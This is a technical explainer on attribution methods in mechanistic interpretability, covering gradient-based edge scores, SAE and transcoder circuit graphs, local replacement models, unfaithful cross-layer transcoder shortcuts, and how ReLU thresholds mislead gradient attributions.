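Speed is a weak reason to use gradients for neighbouring layers at a single token, but a much stronger one for whole graphs. With 16 active features per token in each of six layers, a 100-token prompt has 9,600 active features, and ablating them one at a time would take a separate run for each.

### Building a graph from the scores

Marks and colleagues use these estimates to build a graph that ends in the model's output. Suppose the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let the target m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The nodes are SAE features at particular tokens. Each gets a score for its effect on m:

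node score = (u_patch − u) · ∂m/∂u

Nodes whose score exceeds a threshold in absolute value stay in the graph. Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the two activations (a form of integrated gradients), because the single-point estimate is too low in the earliest layers.

The edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d then gets the score

edge score = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u_patch − u)

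From right to left, the factors are how much u differs between the prompts, how much a unit change in u changes d, and how much a unit change in d changes the output. The edge score measures how much u influences the output through d, so an upstream feature that completely determines d still gets a weak edge if d hardly affects m. To explain why d fired, one would drop ∂m/∂d, which makes d itself the target, as Mueller did for the numbered-list feature.

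The formula works as it stands if u can reach d by only one route. This is the case between a layer's incoming residual stream and its attention or MLP output, since the two run side by side in Pythia and neither feeds the other. But a feature in the stream can also reach the next layer's stream in two ways: the stream carries it forward directly, and the attention and MLP features in between respond to it. The derivative ∂d/∂u includes both. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract whatever passes through each intermediate node m′:

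direct slope = ∂d/∂u − Σ (∂d/∂m′ · ∂m′/∂u)

In the earlier example with an intermediate feature, that feature equals u, and d = ReLU(u + 2·intermediate). The total slope is 3. The slope through the intermediate feature is 2 × 1 = 2, and subtracting it from the total leaves a direct slope of 1. When u = 1, ablation gives the same values, with a total effect of 3 and a direct effect of 1. Without the subtraction, the graph would count the influence through the intermediate feature twice, once on the edge from u to d and once along the path through that feature.

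GPT-2 needs more corrections because its attention output feeds the MLP in the same layer. This gives three indirect routes to subtract between one layer's residual stream and the next: through attention alone, through the MLP alone, and through attention and then the MLP.

SAE errors are also nodes, because otherwise the graph would lose any influence that travels through the part of the activations the SAE fails to capture. An error is a vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, so the obvious way to compute an edge into it takes 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient of m with respect to the error, freezing it, and taking its dot product with the error. One more backward pass from the resulting number scores all the upstream nodes.

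For subject-verb agreement, circuits of under 100 nodes typically explained most of Pythia-70M's preference for the right verb, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to explain half. Performance collapsed without the nodes for SAE errors in the residual stream.

One 86-node circuit shows how the model handles phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must match "athlete" and not "managers". Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the subject's number past it. The circuit explains only 21% of the model's preference for the matching verb, so it is at best an outline of the computation.

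David Udell tried the method on GPT-2 small in a project posted on LessWrong, a forum, and was disappointed with the results. For each of five prompts, his team took the feature with the largest effect on the next token. Only two of the five features matched the model's predictions, a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". When the team traced these two further back, the strongest upstream edges in both cases led to features with no clear meaning and to the same feature for casual exclamations.

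The team concluded that separate SAEs, each approximating one place in the network, can't be combined into a full explanation. Five prompts are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the result doesn't show whether the gradients, the SAEs or the feature labels caused the problem. However, the same method recovered a chain of features for words beginning with C that the team had already found another way.

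### Stopping gradients to isolate direct effects

There is a simpler way to remove indirect influence than subtracting it. A stop-gradient leaves a quantity unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, so its derivative is zero. In the example with the intermediate feature, the formula becomes

d = ReLU(u + 2·stop(intermediate))

The value of d is still 3 when u = 1, but the derivative with respect to u is now 1, the direct slope. Stopping the gradient at every feature except the source excludes all routes through other features from the backward pass. The backward pass still includes routes along the residual stream and through anything that isn't a feature, such as neurons.

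Marks and colleagues also need a stop-gradient to make their SAE features matter to the gradient at all. They insert the SAE into the model and add its error back, so that the activations stay the same:

x = reconstruction + (original x − reconstruction)

When an activation x is written as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, x̂ + (x − x̂), the reconstruction appears twice with opposite signs. Any change to a feature therefore cancels out, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. Treating the error term (x − x̂) as a constant fixes this, but it also blocks the gradient's normal route back to earlier layers. To restore that route, the method copies the gradient from after the SAE to the activation before it.

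Attribution graphs built on transcoders use stop-gradients as well, but there the aim is to leave only linear connections between features.

### Attribution between parts of the weights

The same approach works when the units are pieces of weight matrices. In the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, a part's activation a is the dot product of its matrix's input with the direction the part responds to. The score for the influence of a source part c′ on a target part c is

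attr(c′→c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

The asterisk means that the gradient stops at every part except the source. The first two factors are gradient times activation. The third, g, is the source's causal importance on this input, from 0 to 1. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a part's causal importance by how far one can ablate it without changing the model's output. A part has importance 0 if removing it entirely leaves the output unchanged.

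A part's activation is a dot product, which is almost never exactly zero, so without the factor g, nearly every part would have some influence on nearly every other. Multiplying by g removes the parts that respond to the input but don't affect the result. SAE scores don't need this factor, because the SAE already sets most of its activations to zero.

The source and target are usually at the same token, except in attention, where a source at an earlier token can influence the attention output at a later one. Counting co-activations at the same token misses these cross-token links.

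### Six parts or 150?

Even with this filter, most prompts involve hundreds of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts behind one prediction, the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown." Their 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for new importance values for this sentence, penalizing every part they kept and a low probability of "her".

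They ran the search in two ways. In the simple version, parts with an importance of zero are off. In the strict version, such parts can take any strength from off to fully on, and the search also has to withstand random settings and settings that an adversary picks to spoil the answer. The simple search kept 6 parts and the strict one kept 150. They then tested both graphs under all three conditions:

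| Setting of the remaining parts | Probability of "her", 150-part graph | Probability of "her", 6-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Strengths picked by the adversary | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph omits computation that affects the answer, even though it does very well on the usual test. It is small and easy to read, predicts "her" with more confidence than the full model, and gives the right answer for "The lady lost her crown." The higher confidence is a warning sign because the full model contains both computation that favors other words and computation that counteracts it, and the graph leaves out both. When the adversary switches some of the omitted parts back on, the graph no longer gives the right answer.

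One could object that the adversary is unrealistic. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one with too much freedom can exploit noise in circuits the model isn't using, and they limit theirs to parts that mattered on the original prompt. Even the 150-part graph falls below the full model's 0.586, so it is also incomplete.

A second case provides evidence that doesn't depend on the adversary. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating the layer-1 attention output parts at "v" from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. Removing the same parts from the pruned graph leaves the probability at about 1.000 if all the other parts are off, but lowers it to 0.021 with the adversary. The test with everything else off therefore misses a dependence that ordinary ablation finds.

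Bushnaq and colleagues say in a summary of the work that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found without adversarial ablation. Marks and colleagues' circuits are open to this doubt because their test holds everything outside the circuit at its average value, which is only one of many possible settings.

The gradient scores themselves do fairly well in the comparison, since the six parts are almost exactly the ones with the strongest attributions along the two main pathways of the 150-part graph. One pathway starts at "princess" and passes through a layer-0 MLP part that responds to female names and words about women. Layer-3 attention then carries this information to the next token. Ablating the part at the end of that pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

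For "The prince lost his crown", the strict search kept 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. The simple search again kept six. When the team ran the model on the princess sentence with only the six parts from the prince sentence, it predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

### Strength of influence is not the function

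At u1 = u2 = 1, the gradient scores for the AND gate are 1 and 1. A feature that adds its inputs, SUM = u1 + u2, would get the same scores there, even though SUM is on and AND is off when only one input is on. The scores measure how strongly each input affects the downstream feature at this point, but they don't determine how that feature behaves on other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about their own attribution graphs. A graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output, because each edge records the strength of an influence but not the rule that turns upstream activations into downstream ones. The strengths can also be wrong, for instance when an attention head puts so much of its attention on one token that its gradients nearly vanish.

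The rule is simple for parts in an MLP's first matrix and in the matrices that attention uses to read the stream, because these parts are linear combinations of earlier parts, apart from the normalisation step. It is harder for parts in the MLP's second matrix, because each takes input from many neurons, and each neuron can combine many earlier parts nonlinearly.

To roughly gauge how bad this is, the team measured how often pairs of parts in an MLP's first matrix are important on the same tokens and write to the same neurons. In layer 0, most pairs overlapped very little. Much of the strong overlap was within groups of related parts or involved a few parts that overlap with almost everything. If that holds up, researchers could work out many of the rules by studying a few parts at a time, but the measure is crude and does not show how much these interactions affect the output.

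## Replacing nonlinear layers so that links between features become linear

The link between two SAE features can change from one input to the next because an MLP lies between them. Suppose an upstream feature u feeds two ReLU neurons equally, and a downstream feature d reads the first neuron minus the second:

n1 = ReLU(u + p)

n2 = ReLU(u + q)

preactivation of d = n1 − n2

Here p and q stand for whatever the rest of the input adds to each neuron. If only n1 is on, d's preactivation rises with u at a slope of 1. If only n2 is on, the slope is −1. If both neurons are on, or neither is, the slope is 0. So with the same weights, u can raise d's preactivation, lower it or have no effect on it.

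A real SAE feature usually involves far more than two neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues write the gradient score as

u · ∂d/∂u = u · (∂d/∂y · ∂y/∂u)

where y is the MLP's output. The last factor depends on the state of the neurons, so a score from one sentence doesn't carry over to another. Averaging over many sentences gives a general figure, but that figure no longer shows how much the link matters on any particular sentence.

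### Swapping the MLP for a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues get around this by taking the MLP out of the path. In a model that uses transcoders in place of MLPs, an active feature adds its activation times its decoder vector to the residual stream, and a later feature reads the stream with its encoder vector. The contribution of u to d's preactivation at the same token is therefore

u × (decoder of u · encoder of d)

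Only u's activation depends on the input. The dot product stays the same once training is over.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, call this property edge invariance. It helps predict when the downstream feature d will fire. If one upstream feature was mainly responsible for d on one input and fires again on another, d will probably fire too, unless features with negative edges to d have also become active.

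A transcoder has its own nonlinearity, but it acts on individual features. In an MLP, influence has to pass through neurons that are hard to interpret and mostly shared between features. With transcoders, it passes directly from one feature to the next, and the only nonlinear step is the receiving feature's threshold. Each link is linear up to that threshold, but a chain of several links isn't, because any feature along the way can switch off.

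Attention heads can be treated the same way if their attention weights are held fixed, because what a head copies from a token is a linear function of the residual stream at that token. Ge and colleagues used this to trace a feature in GPT-2 small that fires inside square brackets. In the text "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for opening brackets contributed 104% of the downstream activation at one token and 314% at another. A share can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, and here most of the negative contribution came from a feature for closing brackets. On average, about 84% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution came through a single attention head.

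Transcoder features seem no worse than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and rated them blind. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. At equal sparsity, a transcoder also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as an SAE in all three models they tried. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output, which lowers the reconstruction error. The shortcut doesn't interfere with attribution because it is linear.

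In a harder test, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one does from its links alone, without looking at the text that activated it. One feature was linked to upstream features for a semicolon at the current token and for a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. They guessed that it fires on semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this when they checked the text.

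### Features that write to every later layer

With a separate transcoder for each layer, graphs become long because near-copies of a feature turn up in layer after layer. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues address this by giving each feature one encoder vector, for the layer where it reads the stream, and a separate decoder vector for each MLP output from that layer on. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

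D(1→3)·a(1) + D(2→3)·a(2) + D(3→3)·a(3)

where a(1) lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and D(1→3) holds their decoder vectors for layer 3. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

tanh(c × activation × length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end)

where c is a constant. The joining matters for an objection discussed below.

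Their largest dictionary for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, has 10 million features. About 88 are active at each token, and the reconstruction error is about 11.5%. For the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders give a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders replace these with features in layer 1. Across the whole graph, the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

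Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and their sparsity is hard to set in advance. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the features from all layers together at each token and keeps a fixed total number. The number of active features can therefore vary between layers, which helps because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. On Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active features per token across 36 layers, this left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% when every layer had an equal share and 32.2% for the usual JumpReLU recipe, which used 452 features. Most of the gain over JumpReLU therefore comes from using TopK at all, and ranking across layers adds a little. Because the number of active features is known beforehand, the training code can skip the inactive ones, which made each step 2.9 times as fast.

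### The local replacement model

When the transcoders replace the MLPs in 18L, small errors in early layers grow larger in later ones. Even with the largest dictionary, the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test is fairly demanding because it includes only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match can be much better on easier or narrower text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts from its own memory tasks. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found accuracy close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, and worse results when they replaced every layer at every position.

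A model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, the *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Put the transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant.
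4. Hold all attention weights at their recorded values, so that each head becomes a fixed linear map.
5. Hold the denominator of every normalisation step at its recorded value. Some models also subtract a mean in this step, but that is already linear.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

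The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = (decoder of s) × J × (encoder of t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and J is the frozen Jacobian from the residual stream at the source's layer and token to the residual stream at the target's. J adds up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. Stop-gradients on the MLP outputs block all routes through other features, so the edge measures a direct effect. If s is a cross-layer feature, w sums one such term for each layer that s writes to before t reads.

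Everything between the two features is now linear, so the edges into a feature account for its preactivation completely:

preactivation of t = sum of A(s→t) over all sources + bias

*Circuit Tracing* writes this sum with w in place of A, which leaves out the activations. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use A, as the definition of an edge requires. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have no biases. Where there are biases, as in the image-generating diffusion models that Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace with the same method in *DifFRACT*, a single number for each target can hold all the constant terms.

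This is still gradient times activation, but the target is different, and so is the model between the source and the target. For SAE features, the gradient is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, but in the local replacement model the function is linear until the signal reaches the target's threshold, so the gradient is exact up to that point.

### Three edges worked out

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. The target feature has the encoder vector (2, 1) and a bias of −1. Before it reads the stream, a normalisation step divides by the root mean square of the stream's two numbers. Three sources write to the stream at the target's token:

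- Feature A, at the same token, has an activation of 4 and the decoder vector (1, 0), so it writes (4, 0).
- Feature B, at an earlier token, has an activation of 4 and the decoder vector (0, 1). An attention head gives that token a weight of 0.5 and turns (0, 1) into (−1, 0), so (−2, 0) arrives.
- The reconstruction error of an earlier MLP adds (0, 2).

The stream is then (2, 2), and its root mean square is 2. With this scale frozen, the target's effective weights on the stream are (2, 1)/2 = (1, 0.5).

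| Source | Activation | w | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature B | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Reconstruction error | none | none | 1 |
| Bias | | | −1 |
| Preactivation of the target | | | 2 |

The direct calculation gives the same result. The normalised stream is (1, 1), its dot product with (2, 1) is 3, and subtracting 1 gives 2. With a ReLU, the target's activation is also 2.

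The edges divide up the preactivation, not the activation. If we remove A in the local replacement model, the preactivation falls by 4, from 2 to −2, but the activation falls only from 2 to 0.

They also may not match how the original model responds to a change. Removing B in the local replacement model raises the preactivation from 2 to 4. In the original model, removing B would change the stream to (4, 2), which would raise its root mean square from 2 to 3.16, and the preactivation would rise only to 2.16. The decomposition is exact for the network as it ran, but it predicts the effect of this ablation poorly.

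### From edges to a graph

An attribution graph for a prompt contains four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what causes them, and nobody can interpret them.

One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. But with around a hundred active features at every token, even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by starting at the output and working backward through the most influential features first. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs don't fit well in memory.

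Pruning then makes the graph small enough to read. The procedure takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. In the worked case, the shares are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the error. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If N is the matrix of shares, a single formula covers paths of every length:

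influence = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Taking absolute values discards the direction of an effect, so B counts as influential here even though it suppresses the target.

Ge and colleagues prune during the backward pass rather than after it. As soon as a node's score is too low, they stop the gradient there, so earlier nodes get no credit for influence that runs through it. On 20 prompts that call for completing a sentence with the right name, this recovered more of the model's output than pruning afterward did at the same graph size.

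The unpruned graph also shows how much of the computation the features capture. Its *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by influence. For the target in the worked case, the share is 6/7. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. It is lower because losses multiply at each step. If errors supply 10% of every node's input, paths that go back four steps lose about a third of their influence.

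On Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for their shared budget, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 for equal shares. These are averages, and the graph for an individual prompt can be much worse. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the features for refusal.

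A more successful graph shows why 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Researchers simplified the graph by hand, grouping features with similar roles into *supernodes*, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly on the attention weights, which the method treats as fixed.

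At first, no public software existed for making attribution graphs. *circuit-tracer*, from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), is an open library that needs only a model, a set of transcoders and one prompt. It loads the large decoder matrices from disk only when needed, so it can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion. *CLT-Forge*, from Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), covers the missing step of training cross-layer transcoders. They trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings.

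### Testing the links by perturbation

The graph may not show how the original model computes its answer. The transcoder was trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs, and the error terms make up any remaining difference on this prompt, so the outputs would match even if the graph showed the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

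A cross-layer feature complicates this because it writes to many layers. Some of what it writes at layer 3 may be the original model's response to what it wrote at layer 2, so adding a change at both layers could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, they compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only later layers respond. They keep the attention weights frozen throughout.

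For the sum 36+59, the graph shows separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answer 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the answer was 91. These results support the claim that the routes are separate, but not an exact account of the arithmetic in each.

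In a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on every feature downstream. The rankings of feature pairs by influence in the graph and by measured effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good evidence that the graph identifies the pairs that matter. Since both measures ignore signs, the comparison doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from suppression.

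A successful test of a direct edge means very little. The edge describes how the source's decoder vectors feed the target's encoder vector through fixed linear maps, and the experiment changes the stream along those same decoder vectors and measures the target with that encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with frozen attention, such an edge is "nearly forced" to pass, and it passes by construction if the altered layers run right up to the target. The effect one step further along the graph is more informative. If the graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but whether C falls depends on how the original model responds to the change.

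To test all the knock-on effects together, the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and in 18L, then compared the downstream effects. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew with every layer. Their direction drifted gradually, but their size became very inaccurate, which the researchers suspect is due to the frozen normalisation. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that a transcoder has found the right mechanism.

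The individual case studies had better results than these figures, but their tests were also easier to pass. The team usually changed whole supernodes, often set them to the negative of their original activation instead of to zero, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

### Rewarded shortcuts

A transcoder is trained to produce accurate outputs with few active features, but its training doesn't reward computing those outputs the way the MLP does. Olah's informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature that fires on that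 point and outputs the answer for it.

Training favours the shortcut because it handles the repeated point with one active feature instead of three. But the original network treats the point like any other, so the new feature describes the training data rather than the network. Olah could largely remove the shortcut by also penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. It isn't clear that this would work in language models. A transcoder might manipulate its derivatives with large weights and very negative biases, and if the MLP stores features in superposition, its Jacobian contains side effects that the transcoder shouldn't copy.

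Cross-layer transcoders have a further shortcut available, as Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue. They built a network with two MLP layers that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons for the two XORs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

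g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them in a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both XORs are true, the sum e + f + g + h is 2, so i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. The true computation has two steps, and i depends on the results of the first.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never used a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs whose answer is true and wrote the final result directly. A graph from this transcoder would show the inputs causing i with no step in between. Per-layer transcoders captured both steps, because in them only a second-layer feature can write the second layer's output.

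The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with a decoder vector of length 1 for each. Joined end to end, the vectors have a length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, whereas four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. An early feature that is already active can therefore replace features in later layers with a smaller total penalty, and the tanh makes the reduction larger because it flattens at high values. With TopK, which counts only active features, the extra decoder vectors add nothing to the count.

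If the same thing happens in language models, early layers should have too many active features. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where layer 0 of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from features in layers 0 and 1 when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but the contributions were spread evenly across layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

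They also compared the per-layer and cross-layer graphs on one memorised text, the MIT software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma continues with "sell". The per-layer graph contains late features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text. In the cross-layer graph, the first two layers connect almost directly to "sell", which suggests pure memorisation.

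To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 other prompts with such lists and 20 without. The features fired in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model can't have memorised. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder.

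In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test of the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the idea but replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. Another reader thought the license example might just show that this transcoder had missed a feature. Lange answered that the loss function encourages it to miss features of exactly this kind.

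The toy model shows only that the shortcut can happen. A lookup table needs few features for 16 possible inputs, but could require far too many in a language model. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that the cross-layer account of the license could be correct, with the per-layer transcoders introducing steps that the model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests don't clearly favour either design. Both were about equally accurate on the directions of the changes. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after the change, but their errors then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues had also noticed a missing step. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show.

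In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder gives the most active features (14.4) to layer 16 of 36, where reconstruction is hard, rather than to the first layer. But layer 3 gets almost as many (13.8) even though it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer gets only 0.9. The counts for layer 3 and the last layer fit the idea that early features do some of the later layers' work, but to a lesser extent than in GPT-2.

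Lange and colleagues prefer to fix this by penalising each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. They hadn't tested this, but one reader had tried it on Qwen3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also greatly reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow shortcuts within those layers.

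Experiments on the original model can help show whether a particular graph has left out a step. If the graph shows one early feature writing to several layers, a researcher can block what the earlier of those layers passes to the later ones. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably building up the same feature in parallel. If it breaks, as in the toy network, the later layer needed the earlier layer's result, and the graph has left out that step.

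## Flat regions: when a feature matters but its gradient is zero or misleading

A ReLU is flat below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Its gradient shows which side of the threshold its input is on, but not how far away the threshold is. Switching a feature off often moves that input across the threshold, and then gradient times activation can misestimate the feature's effect or miss it completely.

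### Suppressed features

In the small example, INHIBITION = ReLU(u1 − 2·u2). When both upstream features are 1, the preactivation is −1, where the ReLU is flat, so the derivative with respect to u2 and gradient times activation are both 0. But removing u2 raises INHIBITION from 0 to 1, which is an ablation effect of −1.

An attribution graph would omit this link even if the gradient were right, because its nodes are active features. The *circuit-tracer* library from Hanna and colleagues, for instance, computes the direct effects of transcoder features with non-zero activations. INHIBITION's activation is zero, so it has no node in the graph for u2 to connect to.

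The omission also affects downstream features. Suppose one of them is y = ReLU(1 − INHIBITION). With u1 = u2 = 1, INHIBITION is 0 and y is 1. Without u2, INHIBITION rises to 1 and y falls to 0, so y depends entirely on u2. But the only route from u2 to y runs through INHIBITION, which is off, so the graph would show y's bias as its only cause.

For a ReLU feature, the repair is to use the preactivation as the target. INHIBITION's preactivation gets 1 from u1 and −2 from u2 whether or not the feature fires. If the preactivation p is a linear function of the upstream features, as in the local replacement model, then removing a feature that contributes c leaves p − c. The ablation effect is then exactly

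ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − c)

For u2, this gives ReLU(−1) − ReLU(1) = −1.

Deciding which inactive features to examine is harder. At any one token, the TopK SAEs that Li studied leave more than 32,000 features inactive, almost all of them irrelevant to the prompt. Searching only the features just below their thresholds would tend to miss the strongest cases of suppression, because strong suppression pushes a feature far below its threshold. Another option is to examine features that fire on a similar prompt but not on this one.

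### Overshoot

Suppose a downstream feature, AND, has activation ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1), where u1 and u2 are the activations of two upstream features. When u1 = 3 and u2 = 0.5, AND's activation is 2.5 and its slope is 1, so gradient times activation gives u1 a score of 3. But removing u1 lowers AND's activation by only 2.5, from 2.5 to 0. The preactivation falls by the full 3, to −0.5, but the last 0.5 of that drop has no effect because the ReLU is flat below zero.

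The same thing happens whenever a feature contributes more than the total preactivation. For example, removing Ge and colleagues' opening-bracket feature can't lower the downstream activation by more than 100%, even where its share is 314%. Overshoot can also give different scores to features with equal effects. If a preactivation is 2.5 and two upstream features contribute 5 and 3 to it, their scores differ, but removing either one lowers the activation by 2.5. The formula above corrects this too, since ReLU(2.5) − ReLU(2.5 − 5) and ReLU(2.5) − ReLU(2.5 − 3) both equal 2.5.

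### Redundant causes

The function OR = min(1, u1 + u2) is flat once u1 + u2 exceeds 1. When both upstream features are 1, the gradient of OR with respect to each is therefore zero, even though removing both lowers OR by 1. Removing only one leaves OR at 1, so checking the gradients against single ablations would not reveal the problem.

Mueller calls such cases overdetermined and describes how something similar could plausibly arise. For example, one feature might detect geographical terms and another political terms, with both activating a feature that predicts country names. On a narrow set of texts, the two could have almost the same effect, and a search that removes one feature at a time might miss both. Their effects would differ on more varied texts.

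Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a search that takes less compute. Networks may encode some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, so the missed causes would not be a random sample. Mueller also argues that the problem persists even though neural networks have continuous effects rather than all-or-nothing ones. Researchers usually keep only effects above a cut-off, so a redundant cause with a small effect is still left out of the graph.

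The causes an experiment finds also depend on which prompt it starts from. *Noising* copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into the run on the original prompt, and *denoising* does the reverse. If u1 and u2 are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, noising either one alone switches the AND gate off but leaves the OR gate on, while denoising either one alone switches OR on but leaves AND off. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses these two gates to show that, in a single pass, noising finds all the components of the AND circuit but not those of the OR circuit, and denoising does the opposite.

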